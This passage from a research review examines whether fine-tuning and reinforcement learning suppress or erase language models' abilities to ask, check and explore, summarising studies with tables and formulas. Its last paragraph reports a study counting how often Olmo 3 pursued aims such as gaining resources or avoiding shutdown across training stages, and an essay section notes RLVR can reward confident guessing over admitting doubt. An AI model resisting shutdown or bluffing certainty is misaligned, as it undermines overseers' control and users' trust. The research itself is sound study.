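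The drilled model looks like erasure, because it fails even when someone starts the behaviour for it. Sheikh tried two ways of keeping the behaviour going, then retrained the model on responses to general chat prompts. These responses showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics.

| Attempt to restore the drilled model | Loss recovered after instructions | Loss recovered after bare answers |
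|---|---|---|
| Add "Wait" when it stops too early | 41% | 6.5% |
| Stop it from ending before it closes the reasoning section | 43% | −5% |
| 20 updates on the format of reasoning | 98% | 97% |

Sheikh had decided in advance to treat the ability as lost if neither of the first two methods recovered half of the loss. Neither did, but the retraining showed that this rule was wrong. Five updates on correct mathematics solutions also closed 98 per cent of the gap after the instruction training. The same five updates hardly changed the once-trained model, so they don't simply make any model better at mathematics. The format-only data is stronger evidence against new learning, since the model could hardly have relearned competition mathematics from chat prompts.

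This case shows a weakness in the usual test for erasure. A model may fail to continue a supplied opening because it has lost the tendency to continue, even though it still has the skills needed to do so. It is therefore safer to call a behaviour erased only if retraining also fails to restore it quickly.

In these recovery experiments, Sheikh trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the network, and left the original weights untouched. That makes complete erasure less likely than when training changes every weight. The result also concerns an ability the base model already had. When Sheikh taught the model a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, the same 640 instructions wiped it out in every version.

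### Losses across released models

To find out how much developers' own post-training loses, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions. An average score can hide losses, because a model that forgets one president and learns another keeps the same score. They therefore counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly after it. Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that didn't repeat, so they subtracted the number expected by chance:

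$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\!\left(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\ 0\right)$$

F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, k is the number of options, and the two a's are accuracy before and after. If there are four options and accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent, the correction is 2 percentage points (0.2 / 3 × 0.3).

Losses after instruction tuning were low to moderate, where moderate means 10 to 20 per cent of questions, and were highest in culture and general knowledge. Larger models lost less. Training base models on reasoning also led to moderate losses in knowledge and high losses in culture, but large gains in mathematics and logic. So models do lose some correct answers after post-training, but mostly in areas that depend on remembering facts, while reasoning tends to improve.

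Harmon and colleagues note that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when a model still has it but no longer produces it when asked. Much of the apparent forgetting in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct occurred because the model followed the prompt poorly, sometimes producing random multilingual text. The correction for guessing also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses. If a model gets a question right half the time, its answer will go from right to wrong in a quarter of comparisons even if the model hasn't changed.

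In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy on commonsense questions fell by 3 points in all 12 fine-tuned versions. The study concludes that the models had kept the ability, despite the appearance of ordinary forgetting, and that only its expression in long responses had changed. Retraining a model on a few of the questions it no longer answers correctly and testing it on the rest would help show how many of the losses in the larger survey are of this kind.

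### Suppression first, erasure later

The best evidence that fine-tuning can erase a behaviour comes from continuing it for much longer. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on an artificial language in which every symbol can expand into any of six alternatives, much like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the networks on text that used only three of the six, and the networks soon stopped producing the other three.

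For a long time afterward, the network still processed the missing synonyms like the others. When Luo and colleagues replaced an expansion in the input with a missing synonym, the network's activations hardly changed, and it predicted the rest of the text just as well. The activations for the missing synonyms drifted away from those for the other synonyms only after orders of magnitude more training, and the predictions then got worse too.

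The two changes have different causes. Each update moves the weights by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate η. The push to stop producing the missing expansions always points the same way, so its effect after t updates grows as ηt. The later damage comes from random variation between batches of training data, which partly cancels out and grows only as η√t. The number of updates needed for a given amount of change is therefore

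$$t_{\text{suppress}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{erase}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^{2}}$$

If developers cut the learning rate to a tenth, suppression takes 10 times as many updates and erasure takes 100 times as many. Experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions. A penalty that kept the weights close to their pre-trained values could prevent erasure without stopping suppression.

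Luo and colleagues also ran the relearning test, comparing the fine-tuned network with a new one that started from random weights. The language has four levels of rules, from the choice of individual tokens up to the structure of the whole sequence. After suppression but before erasure, the fine-tuned network relearned the three higher levels much faster than the new network learned them. After erasure, it was still faster at the top level but slower at the other three.

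Slow relearning can result from deep suppression as well as erasure, so it helps to check the activations too. The fine-tuned network was always slower to relearn the lowest level, even while its activations for those rules were intact, because it first had to undo a strong bias against them. This relearning comparison comes from a single run.

The same order of events appeared in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 updates, but its activations for French began to deteriorate only after about 100. From then on, it relearned French much less easily. In code models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues found a similar separation only in some cases.

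We can't infer from these small models how many updates it would take to erase a way of reasoning from a large one. Typical post-training data is also less extreme than English-only text is for a bilingual model, since it usually includes at least some checking and changes of approach. But the results weaken the argument that abilities must survive fine-tuning because they have so far. Most of the recovery experiments involved short training runs, and developers now use far more compute for post-training than they did when the idea of wrappers became popular.

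## Tests of asking, checking and exploring before answering

The strongest form of the claim is that fine-tuning removes diagnostic and exploratory reasoning, so a model answers where its base version would have asked, checked or tried something else first. Most benchmark problems include all the information needed to solve them, so a better test leaves some out, such as a fact only the user knows or the result of an experiment the model has to choose.

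Researchers have built many tests like this, but most cover only tuned models. If a tuned model asks poor questions, tuning may have removed its ability to ask good ones, or the base model may never have had that ability. Finding out which requires testing the same model before and after tuning, and only a few studies come close to doing that.

### Asking questions in conversation

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) counted three kinds of grounding acts, which are things people say to make sure they understand each other. Clarification requests check what the other person meant, and follow-up questions ask for more detail. Acknowledgements, such as "I see", only signal understanding, so they aren't diagnostic reasoning.

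Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both the human and the model messages. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. The table shows the share of messages with each act in the emotional support conversations, where they also studied the effect of training.

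| Writer | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5, with a prompt asking for these acts | 42.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

A model could match the human rate and still ask at the wrong moments. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model and the human used an act at the same point, with Cohen's kappa:

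$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two writers each ask a follow-up in 28 per cent of messages, independently of each other, they will agree about 60 per cent of the time (0.28² + 0.72²), and kappa will be zero. Two human counsellors who continued the same conversations had a kappa of 0.36 for follow-ups.

Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO and tested ten checkpoints from each stage. More SFT had no consistent effect on the model's agreement with the human supporters, but more DPO lowered it for all three acts.

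The evidence that DPO made the model ask less is weaker. Follow-ups fell from 20 to 16 per cent, but the confidence intervals overlap, and acknowledgements became more common. Clarifications were too rare in both versions for the difference to mean much. In a separate set of Llama 7B models trained on human feedback, grounding acts fell by 12 per cent on average after DPO and by 7 per cent after PPO.

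The training data suggest a cause. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset for the Mistral model, 13.8 per cent of preferred responses contain a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of rejected ones. If responses with questions tend to earn lower rewards, preference optimisation should make questions rarer.

GPT-3.5 could still ask follow-up questions, and when prompted to use grounding acts, it asked far more of them than the human supporters did. Shaikh and colleagues say that the prompt improved agreement very little, but kappa for follow-ups rose from 0.12 to 0.26, most of the way to the level between two humans. Kappa for clarifications stayed at about zero. The prompt therefore restored follow-up questions and some of their timing, but it didn't help the model recognize when something was unclear.

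This evidence concerns preference optimisation and doesn't settle what happened before it. The Mistral comparison starts after SFT has begun, so it includes no rate for the untuned model.

### Checking a flawed solution

In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) started from base models. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters) on five skills: calculation, enumeration, simulation, fact retrieval and diagnostic checking. For the diagnostic items, they introduced a small flaw into a worked solution, such as a dropped condition, and had the model find and correct it. For the enumeration items, the model had to list every case that met some constraints, such as all the ways to put coloured balls into boxes.

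Bai and colleagues compared two tuned versions of each base model. One was tuned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematical reasoning traces from a larger Qwen3 model, and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. They trained the smaller versions themselves and took the 14-billion-parameter ones from an earlier study. In the 4-billion-parameter model, SFT raised diagnostic checking in mathematics to about three times the baseline but lowered enumeration and simulation below the baseline. In the 14-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered calculation, simulation and fact retrieval. Reinforcement learning gave more even results. In the smallest model, which they followed step by step through training, reinforcement learning improved all five skills, although checking improved only gradually in physics.

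These results contradict the claim that tuning generally removes diagnostic reasoning. They match Kou and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3 reacted to planted errors more often after RLVR. But the effect of SFT again depended on the training examples. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on shorter chains of thought did best at calculation but lagged in checking and enumeration.

Some of the measured gain in checking may come from wording. Bai and colleagues count a diagnostic response as correct if it reaches the right answer and explicitly identifies the check, typically with a phrase such as "let's recheck". A model trained on traces full of these phrases would have an advantage under that rule. However, they also describe the evaluation program as reading only the final answer, in which case wording would matter less.

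Bai and colleagues attribute the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning to their training objectives, since both methods changed the weights by similar amounts. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the training data also differed. The SFT models imitated another model's reasoning, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own attempts.

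The fall in enumeration is the closest result in these tests to a loss of exploration. But enumeration is only loosely related to exploration, because a solver can list every case while following a single method, or try several methods without listing any cases.

### Adding search to base and tuned models

*Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) tested exploration more directly by changing how models use a fixed number of attempts. The tests used 1,024 of the hardest problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, with 16 attempts per problem. In the ordinary condition, the attempts are independent. In the search conditions, the model writes 32 short openings, a program keeps the six that differ most, and the model completes them. The model then uses the remaining attempts to retry those that failed. One version restarts a failed attempt from a point where the model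 was uncertain about the next token. In the other, the model writes a critique of the failed attempt and tries again.

| Model | Independent attempts | Restarting at uncertain points | Critique and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, RLVR | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
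| Olmo 3 7B, instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B, RLVR | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, tuned | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

Added search helped every tuned model (Qwen's instruct version only slightly) but made two of the three base models much worse. Choraria and colleagues attribute this to how varied the models' attempts are. A base model's independent attempts already cover many approaches, so concentrating on six openings hurts its performance, while a tuned model tends to repeat the same few approaches and gains more from improving them.

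The Olmo 3 base model doesn't fit this explanation well, because it gained from both kinds of search. Its mid-training on other models' reasoning traces may have made it better at revising an attempt, although Qwen3 may have seen such traces too. Qwen's loss may be so large because the program keeps the openings that differ most, and a base model's most unusual openings may not be attempts to solve the problem.

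In two of the families, the base model solved far more problems than its tuned versions when given 16 independent attempts. Part of that gap comes from the limit on response length. The tuned Nemotron model reached that limit, and Choraria and colleagues say this explains both its low score and its large improvement. The search also relies on knowing which attempts failed, so it measures how well a model uses outside feedback, not how well it explores alone.

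They measured the diversity of the reasoning itself, which the comparison of Olmo 3's final answers left out. In all three families, the base models' reasoning was more varied than the instruct models'. Much of the variety came from wrong attempts, especially for Nemotron. After RLVR, Qwen's reasoning was more varied than in its instruct version, while Olmo's was about the same.

### When changing approach pays

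A model that rarely changes approach may have lost flexibility, or it may have learned to start with a good one. Choraria and colleagues work out when a change helps. Suppose that a model picks approach i with probability π_i, that each attempt with it succeeds with probability θ_i, and that the model has two attempts. After a failure, it switches to another approach at random with probability ρ. Compared with repeating the same approach, switching changes the chance of success by

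$$\rho\sum_i \pi_i\,(1-\theta_i)\,(\bar\theta_{-i}-\theta_i)$$

where the barred term is the average success rate of the other approaches. Take two approaches that succeed 10 and 50 per cent of the time. If the model starts with the worse one in 80 per cent of cases, always switching after a failure raises its chance of success from 30 to 55 per cent. If it starts with the better one in 80 per cent of cases, always switching lowers the chance from 64 to 55 per cent.

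When tuning improves a model's first choice, the model can be right to change approach less often. Counting how often it writes "wait" or starts again can't distinguish this from a loss of exploration. Choraria and colleagues didn't test the formula on real models because they had no reliable way to tell a real change of approach from a model that writes "wait" and carries on as before.

### Keeping a correct hypothesis

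In diagnosis, it isn't enough to find the right explanation. The solver also has to keep it as more evidence comes in. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, tested this with hidden programs. A model sees examples of a program's inputs and outputs, one at a time up to eight, and predicts the output for a new input. The programs are written in a language with only five instructions, so Ozelim and Zenil could list every program up to a certain length and compute an exact prediction:

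$$P(s\mid x,E)=\frac{\text{total weight of behaviours that fit } E \text{ and give } s \text{ for } x}{\text{total weight of behaviours that fit } E}$$

E stands for the examples so far, x for the new input and s for a possible output. Shorter programs have more weight. Suppose only three behaviours fit the examples, with weights 2, 1 and 1, and the first two output 10. The exact prediction then gives 10 a probability of 75 per cent.

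Two of the model families in the study have a base, an instruct and a reasoning version. "Fidelity" in the table is closeness to the exact prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is the score for typing symbols at random. "Answers lost" is the number of times, across 120 tasks, that a model went from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing another example.

| Family | Version | Fidelity | Answers lost |
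|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | Base | 0.47 | 9 |
| | Instruct | 0.39 | 39 |
| | Reasoning | 0.36 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Base | 0.45 | 35 |
| | Instruct | 0.31 | 60 |
| | Reasoning | 0.33 | 69 |

The fall in fidelity is weak evidence about reasoning. As Ozelim and Zenil point out, the ranking of models depends almost entirely on the probability each one assigns to the output ending at a given point. Chat training may change that probability for reasons unrelated to inference, and their own reference predicts endings badly on the selected tasks. The prompts also omit the five-instruction language and the preference for short programs, so a model could reason well from different assumptions and still score below 1.

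The lost answers are better evidence because counting them requires only the correct output. The examples contain no errors, but a careful reasoner may still sometimes drop a right answer while another explanation fits. The exact method lost only one right answer for every nine it gained, and it always recovered. Across all the models in the study, about one was lost for every two gained. Instruction tuning barely changed accuracy, so the tuned models' losses don't simply reflect having more right answers to lose.

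Ozelim and Zenil conclude that tuning makes models worse at holding on to a hypothesis. The evidence comes from only two model families, so the conclusion is tentative, but it is the most direct sign in these tests that tuning can weaken a form of diagnostic reasoning. Some of the decline may come from copying. Among the models tested through commercial services, 70 per cent of the wrong answers after eight examples were exact copies of an output in the prompt, most often the latest one. A model that tends to copy the latest output will keep changing its answer as new examples are added. The test can't show whether tuning suppresses or erases the base models' steadiness.

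In another test of how models use information in the prompt, however, fine-tuned models did better than the base model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested recall in four versions of OLMo 2 7B. The base model failed 194 times in 400, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. But in a long reinforcement learning run on code, starting from the Olmo 3 base model, recall in one setting fell from 59 to 51 per cent. A small classifier that read the same information from the model's activations showed no clear trend. These results are consistent with the model still holding the information but using it less, although the lack of a clear trend doesn't prove that nothing changed.

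### Weak questions from tuned models

The other tests use only tuned models. They can't show a loss, but they do show which part of an investigation goes wrong.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, turned the game Battleship into a test for two players. The Captain tries to find hidden ships on an eight-by-eight board, and on each turn either fires at a square or asks a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The value of a question is the amount of uncertainty about the board that its answer should remove, called the expected information gain:

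$$\mathrm{EIG}=H_b\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big)-H_b(\varepsilon)$$

Here p is the probability that the true answer is yes, ε is the probability that the Spotter answers wrongly, and H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the Spotter always answers correctly (ε = 0), a question equally likely to get a yes or a no provides 1 bit of information, the maximum. If the chance of a yes is only 10 per cent, the question provides about 0.47 bits on average. A question whose answer the Captain can already work out provides no information.

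Such worthless questions made up 18.5 per cent of those from Llama 4 Scout and 14.6 per cent of those from GPT-4o. GPT-5 did at least as well as the average of the 42 human players, so weak questions are not a general feature of tuned models. (One condition in the study is called "Base LM", but this means a tuned model that answers directly.)

Grand and colleagues improved the questions without any training. A model proposed several, and a program computed the expected information gain of each and picked the best. This raised the average expected gain by up to 0.227 bits and nearly eliminated worthless questions. So the models could already write better questions than they normally asked but lacked a good way to choose among them, much as some base models can finish a solution that they rarely start. With further programs to choose where to fire and when to ask, Llama 4 Scout won 82 per cent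 of its games against humans, up from 8 per cent.

### Settling too early

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave tuned models a limited number of queries to find the best option in a hidden environment. In one task, the model looks for the highest point of an unknown curve that has many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. In another, it searches a tree in which the branches that look good at first soon stop improving, while others start low and end high. In the third, it looks for the true-or-false settings that satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible.

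The test compared the models with simple programs that try a wide range of options at first and then focus on the best ones. The table shows the best reward found in 36 queries, as a share of the maximum.

| Searcher | Curve | Tree | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning mode | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
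| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

JafariRaviz and colleagues found that, in individual searches, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often spent most of its queries around a peak it found early, or followed one branch of the tree to the end even when the rewards were low. Reasoning before each query made the results worse more often than it improved them. The simple programs had some advantage because the people who wrote them also designed the traps.

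Splitting the 36 queries among several searches improved the results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that in these tasks splitting can't beat the best possible single search. Starting over seems to stop a model from sticking to its earlier choice. Their method of generating the tasks would work just as well on base models, but until base and fine-tuned models are compared, early commitment could come from pre-training, post-training or both.

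### Finding the evidence and not using it

If tuning mainly made models answer too quickly, they should do better when they investigate for longer. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated organisms in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*. Each organism has three visible traits and 20 invented genes that affect one another. One hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, makes the organism ill. A model can raise, lower or block genes and observe the results, then must name the fault and propose a treatment.

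All seven tuned models were better at treatment than at diagnosis. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 cured every one but identified only 55 per cent of the faults. A treatment can compensate for a fault elsewhere in the network, so a cure doesn't show that the model identified the cause.

Models that ran more experiments tended to diagnose better. But a given model was no more successful in sessions where it ran more experiments. Within models, the correlation between number of experiments and success was −0.05, and the models were right in 26 per cent of their longer sessions and 29 per cent of their shorter ones. The difference between models may therefore reflect general ability more than persistence.

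The models usually had useful evidence before they made a diagnosis. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments could identify the fault. Only 24.1 per cent of the experiments the models chose separated the true fault from a rival explanation, compared with 19.2 per cent of experiments chosen at random. But the models ran so many experiments that 91 per cent of the relevant sessions included at least one such result before the diagnosis. The diagnosis was right in only 30 per cent of those sessions.

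Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of past investigations to find out where the reasoning failed. The models had the most trouble working out what should happen if a hypothesis were true. Accuracy was between 88 and 100 per cent when the record included the two possible faults and the result to expect from each, but fell to between 51 and 74 per cent when the models had to work out the expected results themselves.

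Models identified the causal gene in 71 per cent of sessions where they had both raised and lowered its activity, but in only 4 per cent of sessions where they had changed it in one direction. This may be because opposite changes make the evidence easier to interpret, or because a model that already suspects the right gene tests it more thoroughly.

More experiments would not have helped much without better predictions, so a simple loss of curiosity can't explain these failures. A test that only counts questions or experiments could therefore miss the main weakness.

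### Better questions from reasoning models

Some post-training makes models much better at asking questions. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) had models try to identify one of 40 cities by asking up to 30 yes-or-no questions. After each answer, another model removed the cities that no longer fitted. A question that reduces the candidates from 40 to 20 gains 1 bit of information, and identifying the city takes log₂ 40, or 5.32, bits in total. The table shows the harder condition, in which the questioner can't see the list of cities.

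| Questioner | Games won | Bits per question | Total bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 10% | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 93% | 0.42 | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 8% | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94% | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct version | 81% | 0.35 | 5.21 |

The two 30-billion-parameter models had different post-training, so training a model to reason at length seems to have improved its questions. The 8-billion-parameter results come from a single set of weights with reasoning turned on or off. With reasoning off, the model won only 8 per cent of its games, although it could win nearly all of them.

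Some of the failure had little to do with the questions. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B still gained a total of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits on average, which corresponds to fewer than two remaining cities, but it rarely named the right one. It also kept asking until the limit, which partly explains its low average gain per question. As in the gene experiments, the model didn't use evidence it had gathered.

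Llama 3.1 8B won 81 per cent of its games without a separate reasoning mode, so some models tuned to answer directly can still ask questions. Pedrozo and colleagues found that one kind of post-training can do better than another, but they tested no base models, so their results don't show whether either kind does better than no post-training.

### The case for an earlier checkpoint

Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* is an essay, not an experiment. It argues that a checkpoint from before heavy RLVR may be better at open-ended work than the finished model. One of its reasons is that RLVR usually gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so a guess with even a 10 per cent chance of being right earns more on average than admitting doubt. A model trained this way could learn to give a confident answer to a confused question, when philosophers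 often have to reject the question.

The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Conceptual research includes checking steps and holding a long argument together, and models may be good at this because of reasoning training. The essay suggests that RLVR suppresses variety more than it removes it, so one model might generate ideas and another criticise them.

The argument about uncertainty holds if the reward does not account for abstention, but developers can change that reward and also train models on other data. Bai and colleagues' results count against the broader suggestion that RLVR makes a model less critical, at least in mathematics. The suggestion's author knows of no evaluation that compares checkpoints on philosophical or conceptual work, and proposes tests that could begin to do so. One is to ask models questions with false premises, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent,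 and check whether they object less often as RLVR continues.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how much information an untuned model gains by asking questions and then repeats the test on its tuned versions. Existing methods would be enough. Olmo 3 would suit this test because its developers have released versions from before and after mid-training and from every stage of post-training. The version from before mid-training is the most important to include, because the finished base model has already learned from other models' reasoning traces.

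The task could be a game like Battleship or the city game, in which a program can list every possibility and score each question. All versions should receive the same plain transcript of a game in progress, and the tuned ones should also play in their usual chat format. Otherwise, an effect of format could look like an effect of training, as it has in other comparisons with base models. Some games should already contain enough information to answer, so that a model gets no credit for asking unnecessary questions.

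Each game should separately measure whether the model asks before answering, how informative its questions are, and whether its final answer fits the replies. The gene and city experiments show why the final answer needs its own score. To test for suppression, the researcher could write the start of a question, such as "Before I answer, is it", and let the base and tuned models finish it. If the tuned model rarely asks unprompted but finishes questions that are as informative as the base model's, tuning has suppressed asking. If the questions it finishes are much worse, briefly retraining it on other games, alongside a model that never learned to ask, would help to show whether the ability is gone. If the base model's questions are also poor, there was little for tuning to remove.

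The experiment should include many checkpoints within each stage. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) did this with Olmo 3 for a different behaviour, the tendency to pursue aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. On the same 76 test items, the model showed the behaviour 19 times after SFT, 29 times after DPO and 35 times at step 200 of RLVR, but only 9 times at the end. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown a decline and missed the rise to 35.
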